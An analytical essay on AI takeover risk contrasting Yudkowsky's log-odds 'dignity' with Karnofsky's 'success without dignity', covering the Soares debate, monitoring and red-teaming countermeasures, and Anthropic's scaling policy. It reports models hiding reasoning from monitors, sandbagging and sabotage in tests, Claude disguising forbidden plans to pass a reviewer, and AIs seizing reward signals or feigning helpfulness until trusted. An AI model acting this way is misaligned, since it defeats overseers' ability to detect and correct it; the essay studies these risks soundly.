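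Yudkowsky had already used the curve in 2017, in the dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. An investor called Amber asks a security expert called Coral to help a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries, and whose head hardly worries that anyone might cheat them. Amber argues that raising the chance of a secure system from 0 to 10 per cent would be well worth the effort. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds at a million to one against, and thinks some tactful coaching might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one. The chance would still round to 0.0 per cent. Reaching Amber's 10 per cent would take nearly seventeen doublings of the odds. But if the company had started with a 15 per cent chance, the same fivefold improvement would have raised it to 47 per cent.

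### Where humanity is on the curve

Suppose a lab lets outside inspectors verify its security fixes, and this doubles humanity's odds of survival, a gain of one bit. (A single reform is unlikely to do so much, but the figure keeps the arithmetic simple.) If the chance of survival was 0.1 per cent, the reform adds a tenth of a percentage point. If it was 10 per cent, the reform adds about eight points. Two people who start from these different estimates could agree on what the lab did and how well it did it, yet differ by a factor of roughly eighty on how much it added to the chance of survival.

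With eight billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point saves about eight million lives in expectation. When survival is very unlikely, the reform looks nearly worthless only in comparison with other uses of the same effort. But a lab deciding whether to give up a year's lead for the reform, or a researcher deciding whether to devote a career to it, has to make that comparison. An option that would make survival far more likely, such as an international halt, looks much better to someone who thinks the current odds are that low.

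Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree mainly about where humanity is on the logistic success curve. Karnofsky writes in *Success without dignity* that "we aren't stuck at the bottom" of it, and he thinks humanity is in the region where extra effort is worth most. He estimates a more than 10 per cent chance of success in what he calls a "minimal-dignity" future, in which the field working on the risk hardly grows in size or influence and makes no very surprising discoveries. MIRI's researchers also disagreed among themselves. The five in Bensinger's survey gave chances of avoiding catastrophe that ranged from 2 per cent, where one bit adds about two percentage points, to 34 per cent, where it adds about 17.

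Yudkowsky's own effort followed the curve. He writes that he worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when the odds of survival looked closer to even. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

The curve shows the value of each bit, but not how many bits a reform adds. Someone who expects a superhuman AI to escape any containment might think the inspectors add only a hundredth of a bit, whatever humanity's starting odds. A person who dismisses a reform may be pessimistic about the overall odds, about that reform, or about both. Arguing about the curve only helps with pessimism about the overall odds.

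Bits also add up, so ten reforms worth one bit each would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1 per cent to just over 50 per cent. The first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the last about 17 points, though either reform could have come first. Yudkowsky accepts that enough bits would mean survival, but he doesn't expect enough of them. He predicts that a handful of projects will each add a few bits while bad news takes others away.

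### When counting bits goes wrong

One commenter objected that log odds make an incoherent goal. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5 per cent chance of survival, and a gamble is equally likely to leave it with 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. The gamble is better, because its overall chance is 0.55 per cent. But its log odds average −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the plan, so someone who maximised average log odds would choose the plan even though humanity is more likely to die under it. They might also avoid learning facts that could either raise or lower their estimate of the odds.

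Yudkowsky replied that the long-run goal is the plain probability of survival. He said log odds are a guide to short-term choices for someone who expects many more chances to improve the odds a little and none to improve them a lot. He compared this person to a gambler who expects to make many more bets. Staking everything on a 51 per cent chance of doubling the money has a positive expected return, but a gambler who did so ten times in a row would go broke more than 99 per cent of the time, so a sensible gambler stakes only a fraction each time. Yudkowsky said people should pursue dignity, measured in log odds, at least until they are out of "the curve's basement".

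The unit of dignity is therefore a tool for people who think the chance of survival is very low. Someone with Karnofsky's estimate has little need of it, because at 10 per cent the gains in that chance are large enough to measure directly. Both can want to maximise the chance of survival while disagreeing about whether it is high enough to be useful as a day-to-day measure.

### Winning from behind and winning badly

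Yudkowsky also uses "dignity" in its everyday sense of serious, honest and competent effort. He says it would look better on humanity's tombstone if managers had at least heard a proper warning before they went ahead. But a warning that managers ignore barely improves the odds of survival.

The meaning of "success without dignity" depends on which sense of dignity is used. If dignity is a matter of odds, the phrase means winning from a poor position, which hardly anyone would deny is possible. If dignity is a matter of conduct, it means winning despite poor behaviour, which is a more interesting claim and most of what Karnofsky means. He expects society's handling of AI risk to look like "a dumpster fire", and compares it to a damaged bed net, which can have gaping holes without the person underneath getting malaria.

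An honest warning can be dignified in one sense but not the other. A lab might announce that its safeguards won't hold for the models it expects to build in two years, and say what governments would need to do about it. If nobody acts, and the lab and its rivals carry on, the warning still counts as good conduct because it was honest and probably required sacrifice, but it hasn't improved the odds of survival.

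But that verdict uses hindsight. Suppose that when the lab spoke, its warning had a 5 per cent chance of leading to a law that would raise humanity's chance of survival from 10 to 20 per cent. The warning was then worth half a percentage point, or a little under a tenth of a bit. Judging a lab by the odds at the time is fairer than judging it by the result, but it means guessing how likely the law was.

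The opposite case is a lab that discovers that its model could be stolen, delays the release for six weeks to fix the vulnerability, and tells customers that it is improving the voice feature. The lab has slightly raised the odds of survival but lied about the reason for the delay. Yudkowsky would object that the lie also does harm, because people will have less reason to believe the lab the next time it says a delay is for safety.

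In some notes on training AIs to accept correction, Yudkowsky calls it undignified to find bad behaviour in tests and proceed anyway, and even less dignified never to have thought of such tests. OpenAI did better than either when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though it is much harder to estimate how much that decision contributed to the odds of survival.

### Making use of luck

Yudkowsky connects the two senses of dignity through luck. He is sure to be wrong about something in AI, and one of his mistakes could mean alignment is easier than he thinks. He calls this a miracle, meaning only that reality turns out better than his model of it. People could then survive if they had kept their grip on reality and had the resources to take the opportunity, so good conduct now helps them prepare for it.

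Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance of a discovery that makes alignment feasible, and that careless labs would have a 10 per cent chance of using it properly, while careful labs would have a 50 per cent chance. Careful conduct then raises the chance of survival from 0.2 to 1 per cent. If the chance of the discovery is 40 per cent, careful conduct raises the chance of survival from 4 to 20 per cent. It multiplies the chance of survival by five in both cases, but adds 0.8 percentage points in the first and 16 in the second.

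This argument depends on the kind of luck involved. If alignment proves so easy that ordinary commercial training achieves it, careless labs will succeed too, and good conduct will have added little. Good conduct would matter more if a discovery needed a year of patient, secret work by a trusted team while rivals caught up, as it might. Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2021 discussion of AGI interventions, saying that any world able to use a miracle would plausibly need large closed projects full of trustworthy people. He knew of nobody who could run such a project, and wanted to build that ability before anyone needed it.

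Karnofsky also thinks that effort can amplify luck, but he has a longer list of useful preparations, including clear communication, up-to-date knowledge of AI, and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that people who care only about buying time and backing brilliant researchers dislike the other work. Even if he is right, their motives are not evidence about the odds of survival. But nobody knows where a lucky break would come from, and it could be political. In that case, a lab that had spent years being honest with regulators would be better placed than one with a stronger research team and no credibility.

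Yudkowsky warns against expecting much from any of this. He says surprises are more likely to make things harder than easier, just as an engineer who misunderstands rockets doesn't usually build one that reaches its destination on half the fuel. A team may also bring the danger closer by working seriously, honestly and competently to make AI more powerful, and being ready for luck would not make up for that.

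The researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied to the post by proposing a different slogan, and a reader of his reply gave another reason to watch conduct. People may be better at noticing dignity than at noticing small changes in a tiny probability. Even if every plan seems to have a 0 per cent chance, they can still tell which is saner. This helps anyone judging a lab from outside, since nobody can say how many bits a particular precaution is worth.

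The reader added that the sense of dignity has to be about acting sanely and caring about survival, not avoiding a fuss. Companies will be tempted by the second kind of dignity, because issuing a solemn statement about risk costs a lab much less than delaying a product.

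## How a badly handled transition could still succeed

Before he wrote about success without dignity, Karnofsky told several stories about how the arrival of powerful AI might go. In two of them, the world does well because a leading lab and an organization that monitors safety standards both make many good choices. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) includes others in which the world tries to avert a disaster and fails. Two months later, in March, he considered what might happen if hardly anyone made good choices.

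### Luck as the default

In Karnofsky's "minimal-dignity" future, the safety field doesn't grow and there is no surprising breakthrough, but people still do everything they would do for ordinary reasons. Companies still want products that follow instructions, and governments still react to accidents. He puts the chance of avoiding AI takeover in this future at more than 10 per cent, though other things could still go badly wrong.

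Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof falls on people who consider takeover nearly certain, because takeover is a fairly specific event and his minimal-dignity assumptions rule out very little about the future. They need a strong argument that every way of avoiding takeover fails, and he hadn't heard one. He grants that many people will find his picture of success vague and wishful, but even a vague picture counts against certainty.

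The argument doesn't help much in deciding whether the chance of success is 10 per cent or 60 per cent. It also depends on how one describes the outcomes, because "humans keep control of machines cleverer than themselves" is a fairly specific event too. One commenter on the post argued instead from the history of technology, writing that people who introduce revolutionary inventions have almost never shown much foresight, and that social media companies made few efforts to stop their products changing society for the worse. A good future would need a radical improvement in how people manage technology, which is unlikely to happen by luck.

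Social media harmed people without permanently taking control from them, so comparing AI to it gives better evidence about whether AI will go well than about whether AI will take over. The commenter also agreed that general arguments like this count for far less than detailed ones about how hard alignment is and how fast AI will improve.

### Why the first step might be easy

Karnofsky splits the danger into two problems. The first is to build AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and don't try to take over. The second is to stop anyone else from releasing a system that does try to take over, once AI this capable exists.

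In 2023 labs trained their models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, which is often based on human judgments. Karnofsky thought this was likely to produce dangerous AI by default, but he gave several reasons why it might not.

Much depends on how accurately supervisors reward a model during training. The model learns to deceive them if deception earns a better score than honesty, so it has little incentive to learn deception if they usually catch it. It also has few chances to hide anything if they approve each step of a task. If they judge only the result of a long series of unchecked steps, they may unknowingly reward theft or fraud.

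Pretraining might help too. A model that has read a lot of human writing probably understands what a supervisor is hoping for. It also has the idea of fooling the supervisor, but this could be hard under even basic audits and might conflict with other learned habits. If so, a small amount of reinforcement learning could be enough to point it at the intended behaviour. Karnofsky also doubted that capable AIs must develop ambitious goals of their own, since nobody had clearly designed the training methods to produce them.

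A commenter who had published on this question thought a sufficiently advanced AI might consider it likely that rewards come from doing what the supervisor wants, and still try seizing control of the reward signal in case that worked better. The experiment would be worth trying if it had little downside and the AI planned far ahead. He allowed an exception for simple settings, such as chess, where the intended interpretation of the reward is so much more natural that the AI wouldn't bother testing another. This makes Karnofsky's hope more plausible for systems with narrow tasks and short horizons than for an AI running a business.

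Other commenters were more hopeful than Karnofsky, because language models had learned human values from text more easily than many people had expected. One reply was that someone can know what makes people happy without caring about it, as many autocrats do.

### Three simple countermeasures

Karnofsky thinks some fairly obvious precautions might make the transition succeed if luck doesn't. One is to train AI "watchdogs" to make the strongest case they can that another AI is dangerous, preferably with evidence from inside it. People would investigate a random sample of the accusations in depth, and training would then discourage false ones and encourage important, correct ones. Systems with only human-level ability might be very good at finding flaws in similar systems.

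Another measure is red-teaming, in which testers search for situations that make a model misbehave so that further training can remove the behaviour. An ambitious version would simulate situations that testers can't stage, perhaps including a real opportunity to seize power. Karnofsky expected companies to pay for a lot of red-teaming whatever they thought about AI takeover, because misbehaving products lead to lawsuits.

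Labs could also train models on their internal states. If researchers could read signs of dishonesty in the numbers inside a network, they could penalize the dishonesty directly. The model might learn to hide these signs, but Karnofsky hoped that this would be too difficult for a system of about human ability.

He doesn't expect these methods to work indefinitely. More capable models would be better at noticing when they were being tested, and people would find it harder to judge their arguments. But the methods only have to work long enough to produce the first useful and reasonably safe systems.

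### What those systems would be for

Once a lab has safe systems of roughly human ability, it can run a great many copies. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky suggested that even a few months at this stage could yield "millions of person-years" of work. Some of that labour would go into making AI more powerful, but safety research wouldn't have to keep pace forever, because one decisive result might be enough.

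Karnofsky described three ways a badly handled transition could still succeed. AI researchers might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as systems improve, and labs would adopt it widely. They might also demonstrate the danger convincingly and, if governments respond to such evidence, help persuade them to impose strict standards and monitoring. Or some other development might make success more likely, such as AI that finds and patches security holes so well that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

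That last possibility is now partly real. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access. It can also develop ways to exploit those flaws, so this doesn't prove that defenders will gain more than attackers.

In each case, misaligned systems would be rare compared with aligned ones, and the aligned majority could help people keep them rare. Karnofsky considers three main objections to this story and thinks each is less than 50 per cent likely to be right.

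One objection is that AI might improve too fast for anyone to make use of human-level systems. Karnofsky expects explosive progress by historical standards, with perhaps only months between human-level AI and something far more capable. The danger depends largely on whether progress in those months means more AIs or smarter ones. He thinks smarter ones are both more likely and more dangerous, which weakens his case that a badly handled transition could still succeed.

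Another concern is that attack may be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned AIs could destroy everyone, however outnumbered they were. Safety researcher Steven Byrnes had raised a similar concern, and Karnofsky replied that capable people who want mass destruction at any cost do occasionally appear, but haven't managed it. He added that a small number of survivors might be enough to stop the misaligned AIs, and that those AIs would have less reason to attack if they expected to lose. A commenter worried that a single AI could launch a self-copying space probe. Another commenter answered that a missile could probably catch the probe, and that the AI would first have to obtain a rocket without anyone noticing.

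The third objection is that an AI may be unable to reach human-level ability without also acquiring dangerous aims. Nate Soares had argued this point to Karnofsky at length.

Someone can think that each of three arguments for doom is probably wrong and still be very worried. If each had a 49 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 per cent. At 30 per cent each, it would be about 34 per cent. Karnofsky doesn't do this calculation, and it is only a rough guide. The arguments are probably related, which makes it more likely that they are all wrong together, and humanity might survive even if one was right.

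### Judging a net with holes in it

Karnofsky compares the safeguards against AI takeover to a damaged bed net. People tend to merge the claims that the net has holes, that it is useless, and that the person under it will get malaria. He agrees with the pessimists that the safeguards will be full of holes, but denies that it follows that they are useless or that a takeover will happen. In his experience, successful organizations and campaigns, including the one against smallpox, look messy up close.

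It follows that we should judge each of a lab's measures by how much risk it removes, even if the lab remains a mess. Suppose a lab's new model has a 10 per cent chance of attempting a takeover, and a monitoring system would stop three in ten such attempts, cutting the risk from 10 to 7 per cent. The monitor fails the adequacy standard because it misses most attempts, but it is worth having by Karnofsky's standard, under which a lab that declined to build it because it was inadequate would be making a serious mistake.

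A lab that claims credit for its safeguards should also subtract whatever it adds to the danger. If managers release a model with a 15 per cent chance of starting a takeover because they trust the monitor, the remaining risk is 10.5 per cent, slightly higher than before. Karnofsky accepts that such harms count. He writes that essentially every attempt to make the transition go better also risks making it much worse, and one of his examples is working for an AI lab and so speeding up AI.

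Giving a lab credit for its safety work doesn't mean judging it safe. Karnofsky says humanity could be doomed even if its safety efforts go as well as anyone could reasonably expect. He thinks alignment might be trivial or extremely hard. In his 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he rated humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" out of 10 and said he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. He also said that people who press companies for cheap improvements have to be comfortable with making the situation better, even if they can't make it good.

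The bed net comparison understates some of the dangers, because a mosquito doesn't study the net, while a capable AI with bad intentions would look for a blind spot that its monitors share. If three monitors each miss a random 30 per cent of attempts, independently of one another, only 2.7 per cent get past all three. If they all miss the same attempts, 30 per cent do.

Karnofsky described an even harder case to Wiblin. An AI that wanted power might do best to be honest and helpful, and do nothing suspicious, until people had put it in charge of everything. Watchdogs would have no misbehaviour to report, and evidence from inside the model would probably not be convincing. He thinks this puts people who work on alignment in an almost impossible position. His remaining hope is that the early systems may be misaligned in different ways without all seeking power, and that people will use the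 time to make takeover harder.

80,000 Hours summarizes his odds in 2025 as roughly 50/50 that things go well even if humanity stays reckless. This figure isn't directly comparable with "more than 10 per cent", which was a lower limit and applied to a more precisely defined future. By 2025 he was working at Anthropic.

### The exchange with Soares

Karnofsky and Soares debated the third objection in late 2022, and Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which both men reviewed, summarizes the debate. They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful, pursues things that are useful for almost any goal (such as resources, or not being switched off), and doesn't reliably avoid blatantly unacceptable actions like releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that if people push AIs to do ever more creative work and reward them mainly for results, the result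 will probably be such an AI.

The dispute was over gentler training. Karnofsky proposed a hypothetical case that he considered about as safe as possible. It starts with a model a thousand times the size of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Pretraining has made the model capable of doing the work of a leading alignment researcher, whom the two men called Alice. About ten episodes of reinforcement learning then train it to act exactly as she would. A perfect imitation of Alice would be safe, since she doesn't kill people.

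Karnofsky would think humanity could plausibly succeed through luck alone if this procedure had at least a 20 per cent chance of producing AI that was both powerful and safe. If the chance was 10 per cent or less, he would think people needed a major advance.

Soares thought the plan would almost certainly fail. Early in training, the model can predict Alice from shallow patterns, such as her examining one neuron of a network after another. Eventually it has to predict what she does after examining them all, when she must work out what they mean together, and no earlier example shows what comes next. To get this right, the model needs the general habits Alice relies on, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, gaining knowledge that might be useful later and removing obstacles. A model without those habits will be harmless but useless, and will drift without making progress, perhaps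 decoding the first neuron again.

A model with these habits will keep using them after training. It may reflect on its goals, arrive at strange ones, and start removing obstacles to them.

Soares thinks Alice's decency is much harder to learn because her behaviour so rarely depends on it. She doesn't murder strangers for their money, but an Alice who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't either, because it would be a bad plan. The model can therefore predict her well while being wrong about what she values. Also, if the model is bad at gaining power in unfamiliar situations, it will learn from its failures, but nothing will correct values that are slightly off.

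Soares was about 85 per cent confident in this argument. Karnofsky guessed he might reach 70 per cent with much more thought. He thought a realistic amount of training might well teach an AI to avoid egregious acts, which demands much less than sharing human values. He also thought an AI could do excellent alignment research while being stupid in many other ways, and without reflecting in ways that would change its goals.

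Neither Soares nor Karnofsky had much evidence. Soares said his confidence came from a kind of mental game in which he imagined ways for an AI to go wrong and looked for training data that would have prevented them. Karnofsky relied on his own sense of how creative work happens. He also had the impression, which he held very loosely, that machine learning researchers such as Paul Christiano understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. Losing the argument would not have made Soares an optimist, because he regarded the problem they were debating as only one of many ways to fail.

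A later reviewer of the exchange noticed that Karnofsky's hopes depend on an imitation good enough to do original research but not so good that it picks up the reflection that goes with such research. There may be no level of imitation that is both useful and safe. The reviewer added that plenty of real people would abuse unlimited power, so even a perfect copy might not be safe. Still, the reviewer thought neither man had a decisive case, and the burden-of-proof argument requires only that Soares lacks one.

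### Much more reinforcement learning

Karnofsky took some comfort in how labs trained their best models in early 2023, with a great deal of pretraining and "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning". People could check a small number of rewards carefully, so the model would have few chances to benefit from deception. Training an AI on the results of long tasks was also still unwieldy. He guessed that these conditions would get worse.

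Labs' use of reinforcement learning did grow. The reviewer of the Soares exchange had already pointed to the success of o1 and o3, OpenAI models that relied on reinforcement learning to reason through problems. OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reinforcement learning alongside pretraining among the large-scale efforts behind the model. Karnofsky's hypothetical run of ten episodes, which he chose because it was so safe, is now further from actual practice than when he proposed it.

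More reinforcement learning has not led to steadily worse behaviour in tests. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at staying within what users had authorized. But this is OpenAI's account of its own product, and it compares two recent models with each other, not with one trained the way Karnofsky had in mind. The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not stay within scope.

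Karnofsky was right that labs would adopt his basic countermeasures for their own reasons. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misalignment whenever outside users have Astra use tools, which it says takes significant computing power, and it has a parallel system for internal use. It also uses automated red-teaming to find attacks that work on its models, and trains the models to resist them. Much of the red-teaming is meant to counter people who want to misuse the model, so it is stronger evidence that labs will fund such work than that the work would prevent a takeover.

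### Harder to see inside

The countermeasure that depends on evidence from inside the model has fared worse. Recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. This has been the most convenient substitute for reading the numbers inside the network. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile".

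OpenAI's documentation reports a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra is better at controlling what appears in its reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. The news site Forkast reports that scores on a test of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. It also describes a design called recurrent depth that makes the model's internal traces less legible.

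OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes got away with sabotage, but it found no sign that the model was hiding secret messages in innocent-looking text. The company stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors.

That qualification matters because an AI that can hide its reasoning when asked may not want to hide it. But Karnofsky hoped that systems of about human ability would find hiding it too hard, and Astra can already do it to some extent. His watchdogs would therefore have to rely more on a model's behavior, which is little help if the model behaves well only until it no longer needs to.

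Lower monitorability also makes the drop in flagged misaligned behaviour between Sol and Astra harder to interpret. If OpenAI's flags depend partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from better concealment. The published results don't show that this happened. OpenAI concludes that people need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

### AI systems doing alignment research

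The second half of Karnofsky's story depends on AI doing useful safety research, and the evidence that it can has grown stronger. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and power-seeking. For each problem, five copies of Claude read the literature and proposed training methods. They tested each method for about half an hour on one chip, shared their results, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

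Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model whose score rose from 40 to 91 per cent would have closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

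The best methods reduced all ten problems, beat the untrained models on benchmarks Claude had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers.

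Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The human researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Claude did no better when it started from one of the human ideas, a finding more relevant to Karnofsky's story. Claude also cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 the researchers received.

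In a further experiment, the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it raised the model's score on simulated audits to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. This is a small example of one generation of AI helping to align the next, as Karnofsky had hoped.

In the exchange with Soares, Karnofsky described evidence that he thought should change Soares's mind. AIs trained in much the same way as those of early 2023 would become the main contributors to respectable alignment papers while still seeming rather silly in other ways. The papers would have to show that the AI was seriously engaging with the problem. Karnofsky wasn't claiming that many such papers would save anyone. Soares was less hopeful of getting a clear signal, because he thought a lot of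 the alignment work that others found promising was obviously hopeless.

Claude's work probably falls short of that. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of its methods were variations on one published approach, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent used one standard family of techniques. The use of reinforcement learning has also grown much since 2023, so Soares could say that today's systems are not the kind Karnofsky meant. Still, Claude did useful research without any apparent crisis about its goals, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that such work can be narrow.

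Karnofsky also said he would move towards Soares's view if AIs often led research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment. OpenAI says Astra has helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If AIs keep producing original results in mathematics but mostly variations on known methods in alignment, that will count against his view.

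Chen and colleagues found minor cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, about 2.4 per cent. In most of them, Claude resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. The reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8, as was the monitor that later confirmed the cheating, so the two may well share blind spots. Karnofsky's plan would also need very large teams of AI agents, which could bring other problems. Anthropic has reported that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

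The most serious limit is that all ten problems already had benchmarks, so Claude could tell within an hour or so whether a method had worked. Nobody has a benchmark for whether a future system will seize power when it first gets the chance. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which labs now use to train their models.

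*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) explains how automating alignment research could go wrong even if no AI sabotages it. Much of alignment consists of vague tasks whose answers people can't easily check. AIs doing this work could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The lab would then build the next system in the mistaken belief that it was safe, whereas it would at least know if the research had simply failed.

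Crediting labs according to how much risk they remove is difficult. Closing 85 per cent of the gap on a deception benchmark is a real improvement, but nobody knows how much it reduces the risk of takeover. If it reduces that risk by 5 per cent and the lab's managers believe the figure is 50, they may release a system they would otherwise have kept back.

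## Policies that separate the ideal from the feasible

A lab can also accept both standards and keep a separate list for each. The first list covers what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low, and the second covers what the lab expects to manage regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic has organized its safety policy this way since February 2026.

### Two columns

The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a table of four dangerous levels of capability. Beside each, Anthropic puts its own plans in one column and its "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" in another. In shortened form:

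| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, such as filters and controls on who is exempt from them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous by using or stealing its models |
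| Replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | Make the same argument about well-funded teams, probably with security that could stop most states |
| Sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely | Describe its models' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them, in public reports | Make a strong argument that its systems won't do this |
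| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, including AI research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, audit its models, and attempt very ambitious security research | Make a strong argument that no state-backed thief, malicious insider or misaligned model could use its AI to cause a catastrophe |

The right-hand column is Anthropic's version of the adequacy standard. It is looser than Yudkowsky's list because Anthropic asks developers for arguments and mostly lets them choose the means, whereas Yudkowsky specified guards and an air gap. Anthropic thinks third parties with authority over every frontier developer would be the best judges of how strong those arguments are, but no such body exists, so for now each company judges its own.

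Anthropic also indicates how closely it expects its plans to match its recommendations. It expects to keep meeting them for simple weapons and for sabotage, but makes no such prediction about weapons that need rare experts. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, and that it can't guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The gap between its plans and the ideal is therefore smallest for the weaker systems and largest for the ones most likely to be capable of a takeover.

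The goals in the middle column are modest enough that Anthropic sometimes reaches them early. In February 2026 it gave itself until January 2027 to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Its own methods had to match everything that hundreds of outsiders had found through its bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October, using an automated system. Anthropic itself compared the system with bounties run between April and September, and the comparison covered only the filters against biological weapons.

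### When Anthropic would delay

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

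Both versions had an escape clause. GovAI explains that the first version's clause applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

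Anthropic's current promises about delay are in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three situations. In one, Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

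In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic would then delay until it had reduced risk at least as much as those competitors had. Finally, if a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

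Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or if all its serious rivals are careful. The promise doesn't cover a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may be the most likely situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Karnofsky believes that at least some companies close behind would take advantage of a rival's pause. If both are right, the promise doesn't apply, and Anthropic can decide for itself whether to delay. It says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

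The two promises of delay also require a highly capable model, which Anthropic defines as one that meets its threshold for automated research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also covers a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency normally each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double speed, a year would bring two years' gains, 9 × 9, or about 81-fold.

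Version 3.4 made this harder to trigger. Suppose a shortage of chips slows progress while AI tools speed it up, so the overall rate stays about the same. Anthropic now says this wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The definition makes sense for Anthropic's purpose, which is to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. But a lab could hand over much of its research to AI systems before Anthropic's promises of delay took effect.

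The old policy had an earlier threshold, for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it adopted version 3.0 of the policy, which has no such threshold.

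A sceptic would say Anthropic dropped the old rule because it was about to matter. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year because of flaws in the policy's design, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it thought the old rule didn't require one. Both explanations could be true, since Karnofsky also describes how the high thresholds distorted the company's assessments as its models approached them.

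None of the four revisions listed up to version 3.4 added a duty to delay. The next steps toward one came from outside the policy in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described some voluntary restraints that he said Anthropic hoped "to formalize over time". One is an experimental 14-day wait between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable.

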